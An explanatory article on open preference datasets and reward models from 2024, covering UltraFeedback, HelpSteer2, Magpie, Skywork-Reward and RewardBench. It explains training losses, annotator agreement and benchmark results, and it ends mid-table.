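# Open preference datasets for reward models in 2024: HelpSteer2, Magpie, Skywork-Reward and Tülu 3

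## Reward models and the open preference data available in early 2024

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how good a judge would find the answer. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a language model towards answers that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, and a judge has marked the better answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The judge may be a person or another language model.

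During 2024, several groups published data for training reward models. In June, NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, which contains human ratings. Magpie, in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, appeared the same month. The Skywork team released a filtered set of 80,000 preference pairs in the autumn, and in November the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released the preference mixtures behind its Tülu 3 models. All of these were in some way responses to the data that was publicly available at the start of the year.

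### How a reward model learns from pairs

Comparisons are easier to collect than absolute ratings. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that people struggle to rate answers accurately but can usually say which of two they prefer. Both answers may be wrong, because the chosen one only has to be better than the other.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single score. They then need a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about the judge. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

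P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the scores that make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, this amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model hardest on pairs where its scores strongly contradict the label. This helps when the label is right, but a mislabelled pair that a good model would rank correctly pushes it strongly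 in the wrong direction.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would not change the result, so a score of 2.0 means little by itself.

A reward model has two main uses. The simpler is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. The other is reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, in which the chatbot's answers are scored and it is updated to favour answers that score well. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting version, because a reward model is only an approximation and its scores become less trustworthy on text unlike its training data. PPO is also hard to run because, as Dong and colleagues point out, it keeps several large models in memory at once and needs a lot of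 tuning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It computes an answer's implicit reward from the chatbot's own probabilities as β · log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may diverge. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher π / π_ref than the rejected one. A preference dataset can therefore be used for either reward modeling or DPO, and many of the datasets below first became popular through DPO.

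### Ageing human labels and private company data

The best-known open set with human labels was HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022. Its annotators compared two answers from an early 52-billion-parameter version of Claude. Annotators for Open Assistant, from 2023, also rated each answer for quality, creativity and humour on a five-point scale, according to *HelpSteer* (2023), the paper on NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind.

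By 2024 these sets had become less relevant for training the best-aligned models, according to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Part of the problem was their short answers. Those in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF average about 95 tokens (word fragments), far fewer than a 2024 chatbot would write, and a reward model trained only on early, terse answers has had little training in telling two good long ones apart.

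The labels were noisy too. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models of 125 and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and used them to relabel the rest. Larger models trained on only the 30% of relabelled pairs where the small models were most confident did better than those trained on the human labels for all the relabelled pairs. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the judge was another reward model and each result comes from a single run, but any gain would be surprising if the human labels were clean.

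Companies had newer data but mostly kept it to themselves. Wang and colleagues note that Meta disclosed training Llama 2 on more than a million comparisons but gave few details. Cost is one reason outsiders could not easily collect their own data. Lambert puts a small six-week order from a data vendor at around $500,000, and adds that vendors' default contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data. In late 2026, Lambert still could not name an open model whose makers had released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

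### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the judge

The obvious way to avoid the cost was to have a language model do the judging. UltraFeedback, which a group led from Tsinghua University released in 2023, did this on a larger scale than any earlier open set. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe three stages in *UltraFeedback*.

UltraFeedback began with 63,967 prompts from six public collections. These included 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and 10,000 from each of two sets of chatbot instructions. The rest came from a broad collection of language tasks and two sets that test truthfulness.

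To collect answers, the group drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B. The group deliberately included models of several sizes from the same family. Models in a family tend to write in a similar style, so if the large one beats a rival and the small one loses, a reward model gains little by learning to always prefer one style.

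GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated all four answers to a prompt together, using a written description of what each score meant, and had to give a reason for each rating. In a separate pass, it reviewed the answers one at a time and gave each a written critique and an overall score.

To check the result, Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and measured how often it agreed with human choices in four older datasets. It agreed 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best open reward model with results on all four. Adding training data from three older human-labelled datasets raised the average to 71.0%, though much of that gain came on tests drawn from those same three datasets. On the fourth test, the added data made almost no difference (65.2%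 against 65.1%). These results are fairly good evidence that a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings can predict human preferences it was not trained on.

UltraFeedback has four rated answers per prompt, but most users wanted preference pairs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, made the most widely used paired version, known as "binarized" UltraFeedback. They took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They chose at random, rather than always rejecting the worst answer, because they wanted variety and a harder training task.

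Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, then looked through the examples and found that some answers with scathing critiques had an overall score of 10, the maximum. It identified about 2,000 problem cases. Tunstall and colleagues write that they ranked answers by mean score, but according to Argilla, their published pairs relied on the faulty overall score. Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four aspect ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of them.

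Two thousand errors among 64,000 prompts are too few to explain a change that large, so most of it must come from GPT-4's two ways of scoring, which often disagreed about which of the four answers was best. Yet the new pairs barely changed the test results. A model that Argilla trained on them with Zephyr's recipe won 91.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval chat test, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored marginally lower on MT-Bench, another chat test. Either many of the swapped answers were about equally good, or these tests were too coarse to detect the difference.

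A second problem was contamination, or overlap between the training data and the test used to judge the result. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Lambert (natolambert on Hugging Face) pointed out that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which developers were reporting scores for models trained on UltraFeedback. Argilla conceded that its own score was probably inaccurate. A later "cleaned" version, which Argilla lists in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, keeps the averaged ratings and drops the TruthfulQA prompts.

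Averaging also involves a choice about what counts as good. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that on 500 UltraFeedback pairs, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the binarized label 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained for safety agreed only 45.2% of the time. The abstract describes this as a hidden preference for helpfulness over safety. However, 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and none of UltraFeedback's six prompt sources is a safety collection, so most of these pairs might give a safety scorer little basis for choosing between responses. The more cautious interpretation is that UltraFeedback's labels contain almost no information about safety, and anyone who needs that information has to add it from elsewhere.

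### Preference 700K: everything in one pile

In the spring of 2024, Dong and colleagues gathered the open preference sets they could find, converted them to one format and trained reward models on the result. The mixture they released, usually called Preference 700K, has eight sources. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists them with their sizes.

| Source | Pairs | Content | Judge |
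|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | General prompts | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | Multi-step reasoning | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF (helpful part) | 115,396 | Conversations | People |
| SHP | 93,301 | Reddit posts and comments | Reddit users' votes |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | Business tasks such as summarising | People |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | Safety questions | People |
| Capybara | 14,811 | Multi-turn dialogue | GPT-4 |
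| Orca | 6,926 | General instructions | GPT-4 |

The counts add up to about 796,000. Dong and colleagues also describe a filter that removed roughly 10% of the data, including wrongly labelled conversations and pairs with nearly equal scores. This filtering may explain the rounder number in the name.

UltraFeedback supplies over 40% of the pairs, partly because Dong and colleagues kept every pair that was not a tie, up to six from the four answers to each prompt. The binarized version of UltraFeedback keeps one pair per prompt. GPT-4 was the judge for about two thirds of the whole mixture, so the eight datasets together rely heavily on one model's judgments.

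On RewardBench, AI2's test for reward models, a reward model trained on a slightly larger version of this mixture got 87.8% of the safety pairs and 86.4% of the reasoning pairs right. An earlier model, trained on UltraFeedback and three other sets without dedicated safety or reasoning data, got 55.0% and 62.4%. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the added data and a stronger base model, Llama 3 instead of Llama 2, but both changed at once, so it is unclear from this comparison how much each contributed.

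### RewardBench: a shared test

Before March 2024, reward models were hard to compare. Developers mostly tested them on held-out pairs from older datasets, where disagreement among annotators capped accuracy at around 60 to 70%. Newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test set. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that a person has verified, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other.

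The pairs fall into four categories. Chat (358 pairs) mostly compares a strong model's answer with a clearly weaker one. Chat Hard (456) contains trick cases, including polished answers to a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Safety (740) rewards refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that sound alarming, such as those with trigger words. Reasoning (1,431) compares correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and correct math solutions with faulty ones.

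The reward model scores each answer separately and gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. Each category's score is the share of pairs the model gets right, except that mathematics and code count equally within Reasoning. The overall score is the average of the category scores, so one Chat pair counts as much as about four Reasoning pairs.

The original formula also included a fifth part, the older test sets, at half weight. Many later papers leave it out, which affects comparisons between scores. Dong and colleagues' reward model scored 99.4 on Chat, 65.1 on Chat Hard, 87.8 on Safety and 86.4 on Reasoning, an average of 84.7. Including its 74.9 on the older sets lowers the average to 83.6.

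Lambert and colleagues put the results on a public leaderboard and had soon evaluated more than 80 models. Dataset makers could train a standard model on their new data, submit it, and compare its score with others' without the expense of training a chatbot to test the data, though how well the score predicts the data's quality is a separate question. In the paper's ranking, the ten best open models all scored above 96 on Chat but between 51 and 77 on Chat Hard, so the surest way to raise a model's rank was to use data that taught it to reject well-written wrong answers. By October, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, were citing first and seventh place on the leaderboard as evidence for their dataset.

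## HelpSteer2: ten thousand prompts rated by people, June to October 2024

OpenAI and other model providers forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models, so a company that trained its own chatbot on a dataset labelled by GPT-4 risked breaking those terms. Companies could safely use HH-RLHF, Open Assistant and NVIDIA's first HelpSteer, but these produced weaker models, according to conference slides by Wang and colleagues. NVIDIA wanted a dataset that was both strong and safe for businesses. It released HelpSteer2 in June 2024 under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the data, including commercially, if they credit the source.

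### Collecting the ratings

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, and the rest are NVIDIA's own, mostly business tasks such as summarising. To avoid licensing trouble, Wang and colleagues deleted the chatbot's replies from the ShareGPT conversations. In the 29% of prompts that have several turns, they replaced the missing replies with ones from their own 22-billion-parameter model. They gave the model all the user's messages in advance so that its replies would fit what the user wrote next.

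To avoid collecting many similar, easy prompts, HelpSteer2 sorted them into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across the topics. A language model rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, and the most complex level got twice the weight of the others.

The two answers to a prompt always came from different sources. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which ranged from 8 to 340 billion parameters, wrote 86% of the answers. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, wrote 8%, and people wrote the remaining 6%.

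About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data vendor Scale AI, rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, compared with one in the first HelpSteer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Each annotator scored both answers to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to keep the scores consistent.

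The answers averaged about 1,490 characters, three times as long as in the first HelpSteer, but the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. A reward model trained on these ratings should therefore learn little preference for long answers. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so those two ratings provide nearly the same information.

Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because they did not expect the annotators to know other languages or how to program. NVIDIA also left out material that the annotators flagged as unsafe. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer2 therefore gets no direct evidence about what makes a good program, a good answer in Chinese or a sensible refusal.

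### How far the raters agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij · O_ij) / (Σ w_ij · E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)²

Here O_ij is the share of answers that one rater scored i and another scored j, and E_ij is the share expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squared differences, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

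In the first batches, kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three closest ratings for each answer. For example, ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 average 0.8, but the three closest average 0. These changes raised kappa to 0.706. NVIDIA then dropped prompts where the three closest helpfulness ratings spanned more than 2 points, such as 1, 2 and 4. This removed about 10% of the samples and raised kappa to 0.791. In all, the process discarded about half of the annotations.

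Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding the ratings furthest from the rest increases agreement whether those ratings were careless or reflected honest minority opinions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the unfiltered annotations to find out which they were. They report a kappa of 0.389 for the full data. In 24% of pairs, raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

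Zhang and colleagues then classified a sample of these disagreements by hand, allowing several causes for each. Length played a part in 44% and formatting in 32%, compared with 24% for errors in the answers and 22% for unclear prompts. In one unclear prompt, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, while the other displayed a command prompt as if it were the server. Both are fair readings of the request. The classification is itself a matter of judgment (agreement between the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.58), but most of these disagreements are hard to attribute to carelessness.

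*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that a model can learn from systematic disagreement but not from random error. NVIDIA's filter removes both. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings and found that it scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Training a chatbot with such scores would push it towards an answer that only some raters preferred almost as strongly as towards one that raters agreed was better.

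There is also evidence that the filter helps. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a follow-up set of comparisons of the same answers. Putting back the pairs with wide disagreement lowered a reward model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotation instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. But RewardBench mostly tests pairs where one answer is clearly better, so it probably wouldn't detect any harm the filter does on questions of taste.

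### Predicting ratings instead of winners

Since HelpSteer2 has a rating for each answer, NVIDIA could train a regression reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts five ratings, one per attribute. Training minimises the mean squared error, the average of (predicted rating − actual rating)². If the raters gave an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.2, the squared error is 0.64.

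Wang and colleagues preferred predicting ratings to using the Bradley-Terry loss because ratings carry more information than a record of which answer won. They also argued that a separate output for verbosity should help the model tell length apart from quality, whereas a model trained only on winners may learn that longer answers tend to win.

Their third reason is that a regression model's scores can be compared across prompts, because they are tied to the raters' scale, on which 4 means extremely helpful whatever the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so a model trained with it can give higher scores on some prompts than on others. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. Comparable scores are useful for filtering training data, where a developer may want to keep every answer above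 a fixed standard.

### RewardBench in June 2024

A regression model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0 on RewardBench, the highest score on the leaderboard on 12 June 2024. Few outsiders could afford to run a model of that size. In a more informative test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on HelpSteer2 and on three older human-labelled datasets.

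| Training data for Llama 3 70B | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2 had no advantage on the easy Chat pairs, where it was level with Open Assistant and behind the other two. It led by over 20 points on Chat Hard, where the wrong answers are polished. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because most of HelpSteer2's answers are fairly good and the raters had to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. They were surprised by the high Safety and Reasoning scores, and suggest that learning to recognise factual correctness carried over to math and code.

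The comparison probably favors HelpSteer2 slightly, because all four models used the same training settings and the older datasets might have done better with their own. The settings alone probably don't explain a gap of almost 10 points. It is harder to tell which improvement mattered most, because HelpSteer2 differed from its predecessor in its prompts, answers and number of raters all at once.

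HelpSteer2 also did not fully close the gap with GPT-4's labels. ArmoRM, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters whose training data included GPT-4's judgments, scored 90.8, while the 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. That was still by far the best result available to a company worried about its licences. By November, according to Wang and colleagues, the dataset had over 300,000 downloads and all of the top ten models on RewardBench had used it. It did less well in some later comparisons with other datasets.

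### Training a chatbot with the reward model

Wang and colleagues next used the 70B reward model to train a chatbot. They gave the base version of Llama 3 70B SFT on 100,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and then tried three methods. One was DPO on HelpSteer2's pairs, followed by a second round of DPO on new answers ranked by the reward model. Another was PPO. The last was SteerLM 2.0, NVIDIA's own method, which trains a chatbot to write answers with requested ratings, such as 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and then requests those ratings when the chatbot is in use.

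| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 8.04 | 63.2 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, second round | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 61.8 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

No method beat SFT on all four tests. DPO did best on TruthfulQA, perhaps because the more helpful answer in a HelpSteer2 pair is usually also the more correct one. PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that HelpSteer2 has too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses here, so the chatbot could get worse at them without losing reward. The differences on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, are mostly within its margin of error of about 2.5 points.

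NVIDIA stressed that on each test, at least one of its models matched or beat Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had trained on 10 million examples. NVIDIA's models needed far less data, but no single one matched Llama on every test. Much of their performance also came from the SFT data. With SFT on Open Assistant instead, the MT-Bench score was 6.75, compared with 7.96 in the table, and the best use of the reward model added only 0.32 to that 7.96.

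### HelpSteer2-Preference: comparing the same answers

After rating both answers, the annotators had also compared them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) through −1 and 1 (slightly better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. They explained each choice in writing. NVIDIA released these comparisons in October 2024 as HelpSteer2-Preference.

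The new data allowed a fair test of regression against Bradley-Terry, because the same people had judged the same answers with both ratings and preferences. Earlier datasets contained only one or the other, so comparisons could not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

Wang and colleagues filtered the comparisons much as they had filtered the ratings. They took the three closest votes for each pair and discarded the pair if those votes spanned more than 2 points. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest votes were −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair was discarded. Otherwise, the average of the three votes, rounded to a whole number, became the label. They also left pairs labelled 0 out of training, such as a pair with votes of −1, −1 and 1, which average −0.33. This left 7,118 pairs, and kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

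The comparisons captured preferences that the ratings missed. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues compared it with two versions that use the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3. Writing Δ for r_chosen − r_rejected, the three losses are:

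- regular: −log σ(Δ)
- margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

Take a chosen answer with a score of 2.0, a rejected answer with a score of 0.5, and a preference of strength 3.

| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.5 (right order) | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 2.0 (wrong order) | 1.70 | 4.51 | 5.10 |

The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, trains the model to score the preferred response about 3 points higher when the preference is strong. If the model scores it only 1.5 points higher, the loss is 1.70, the same as the regular loss for scoring it 1.5 points lower. The scaled loss, NVIDIA's idea, has the same effect as showing the model a strength-3 pair three times. It stays fairly low when the order is right and is high when the model reverses a strong preference. Wang and colleagues add that the scaled loss should tolerate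 labelling mistakes better, since annotators are more likely to err on slight preferences, which count least.

All the models in this comparison started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The models trained with the regular and margin Bradley-Terry losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. A regression model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences.

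These results weaken part of NVIDIA's case from June. Regression was not clearly more accurate, and predicting all five attributes scored slightly lower (92.4) than predicting helpfulness alone, so there was no sign that a separate verbosity output helped. The five-attribute model scored 3.6 points higher than the June model, which was trained on the same ratings by the same method. Most of that gain probably comes from the newer starting model.

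Combining the two methods worked best. Training first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons with the scaled loss gave a score of 93.7. Pairs made from the old ratings brought no such improvement (92.9), which suggests that the comparisons contained new information. Wang and colleagues then extended the second stage's change in the model's weights further in the same direction, which raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

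Small differences between these scores deserve little weight, because for each setup the team reported whichever of up to four saved versions scored highest on RewardBench. RewardBench's maintainers also found possible contamination in 42 training prompts, which shared a run of seven words with prompts in the benchmark. Retraining without them lowered the 93.7 score only to 93.3.

The benchmark was biased against NVIDIA. GPT-4 had supplied the correct labels for part of Chat Hard, and the training data for Skywork's leading reward model included GPT-4's judgments. NVIDIA's best model was 11 to 19 points behind Skywork's on the parts labelled by GPT-4, but within about 2 points of it on the parts labelled by people.

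The new reward model was also more useful for training a chatbot. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 55.7 on Arena Hard before this training. PPO lowered the score to 49.3 with the June reward model and raised it to 58.6 with the new one. Switching from PPO to REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, made a bigger difference than changing the reward model, raising the score to 85.0 with the same new reward model. REINFORCE has the chatbot write four answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three, whereas PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. The answers also became about a quarter longer, and GPT-4 was the judge, so the size of the improvement for human users is less certain.

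### HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025

NVIDIA's next dataset filled the main gaps in HelpSteer2's coverage. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, of which 22% concern code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The dataset includes 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. It drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged STEM questions needed a relevant degree. NVIDIA remained careful about licensing and signed an agreement with Mistral to release answers from two Mistral models under CC-BY-4.0.

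Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench because the best models now scored above 95 and the formatting of some pairs revealed the right answer. They switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench includes wrong answers that differ from the right one by as little as a word, and varies length and formatting to test whether these mislead the model. JudgeBench has correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions in areas such as logic and programming.

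| Training data for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general, STEM and code parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |

NVIDIA's headline results, 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, came from two different models, each trained on part of the data. A model trained on the full dataset, which is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2-Preference, scored only about 1 point higher on RM-Bench and 0.3 higher on JudgeBench than one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. The parts of the dataset seem to have conflicting effects. The model trained on the multilingual part was much less affected by response length than the one trained on the English parts.

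The code comparisons did not bring the expected gain either. A model trained on them alone scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's coding questions, the same as the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has no code. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark checks only whether the program works.

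## Magpie and Skywork-Reward: synthetic pairs and heavy filtering, June to October 2024

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the same month as HelpSteer2. Meta's Llama 3 chat models wrote both the questions and the answers, and another model picked the better answer, so the dataset used no human prompts or raters.

### Getting a chatbot to write the user's questions

A chat model processes a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where the user's message starts and ends. It predicts what text comes next, and its training includes many conversations in this format. Magpie gives Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely continuation is something a user would ask, so the model generates a question and stops at the end of the turn. Magpie then feeds the question back in the normal way, and the model answers it.

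The model samples its words partly at random, so repeating the first step produces a different question each time. Earlier methods gave a model some human-written questions and prompted it for more like them, but the new questions were often too similar to the originals. Magpie needs no examples, though its questions still reflect the model's training. Over half of the questions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama were requests for information.

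Xu and colleagues generated 3 million question-and-answer examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (Magpie-Air) and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version (Magpie-Pro). Renting the hardware would cost $0.12 per 1,000 examples for Air and $1.10 for Pro, or roughly $1,500 for all 4 million. Preference pairs cost somewhat more because they require a second answer and a judgment of which is better, but they still cost far less than human comparisons.

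To make the pairs, Xu and colleagues selected 100,000 questions for each model and sampled five answers to each question. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and the highest-scoring became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Since the same model wrote both, a reward model trained on these pairs can't identify the chosen answer just by recognising the style of a stronger chatbot.

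### Whose preferences ArmoRM learned

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM on top of Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 8B reward model. (This is a different Wang from the one at NVIDIA.) ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for an answer, such as truthfulness, safety and code readability. A small additional network reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count. The final score is:

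R = Σ g_i · (r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity)

Here r_i is a predicted rating, g_i is its weight for this prompt, and the weights add up to 1. Most of the ratings rose with an answer's verbosity, so ArmoRM's formula subtracts λ_i times the verbosity rating from each r_i. Each λ_i was chosen so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

Suppose an answer has corrected ratings of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. On a harmless prompt, where the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 0.63. On a risky prompt with the weights reversed, it scores 0.87.

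No person judged the Magpie pairs, and ArmoRM learned to rate responses mostly from GPT-4. The training data for its 19 ratings contains about 585,000 examples. GPT-4 rated the 440,000 from UltraFeedback and Prometheus, and people rated the 65,000 from HelpSteer and the safety dataset BeaverTails. GPT-4 was also the main judge in the training data for Dong and colleagues' model. Magpie's pairs are therefore largely an indirect record of GPT-4's preferences, which matters to a company that wants to avoid GPT-4's output for legal reasons.

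### Strong chat scores and weak mathematics

Xu and colleagues tested the data by training the Llama 3 8B base model, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then with DPO. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Data for SFT, then for DPO | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) |
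|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, then UltraFeedback | 8.3 | 18.4 |
| Magpie-Air for both | 22.7 | 45.5 |
| Magpie-Pro for both | 25.1 | 50.1 |

Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 22.9%. The gap between 50.1% and the UltraFeedback model's 18.4% doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs, because the two models also had different SFT data. They were already 17 points apart before DPO, which widened the gap to 32.

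DPO added more points with Magpie-Pro's pairs (25) than with UltraFeedback's (10), but the comparison is rough. Magpie-Pro had 100,000 pairs against UltraFeedback's 64,000, its answers came from a newer model, and the two runs started from different models. The judge's scores may also have been biased towards Magpie, because ArmoRM was trained mostly on GPT-4's ratings, and its pairs would tend to train a chatbot to give answers that a GPT-4 judge scores highly.

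Mathematics was a weakness. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the model trained with SFT on Magpie-Pro got 47.9% right, against 71.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 67.0% for a model trained on OpenHermes 2.5, an older public dataset. Xu and colleagues blame the small share of reasoning questions in Magpie. They used the same method to generate 150,000 more examples in mathematics, code and reasoning, and adding these raised the score to 63.1%.

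### Skywork's selection of 80,000 pairs

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, used Magpie to build a smaller collection, which it released in September 2024. Liu and colleagues began with seven public datasets containing about 378,000 pairs. Over 90% of the pairs came from four Magpie sets, including Magpie Ultra, which Argilla had made with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The final collection has 81,973 pairs.

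| Source | Pairs kept | Who wrote the answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Six models and people | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight models | People |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
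| Magpie Air | 42 | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

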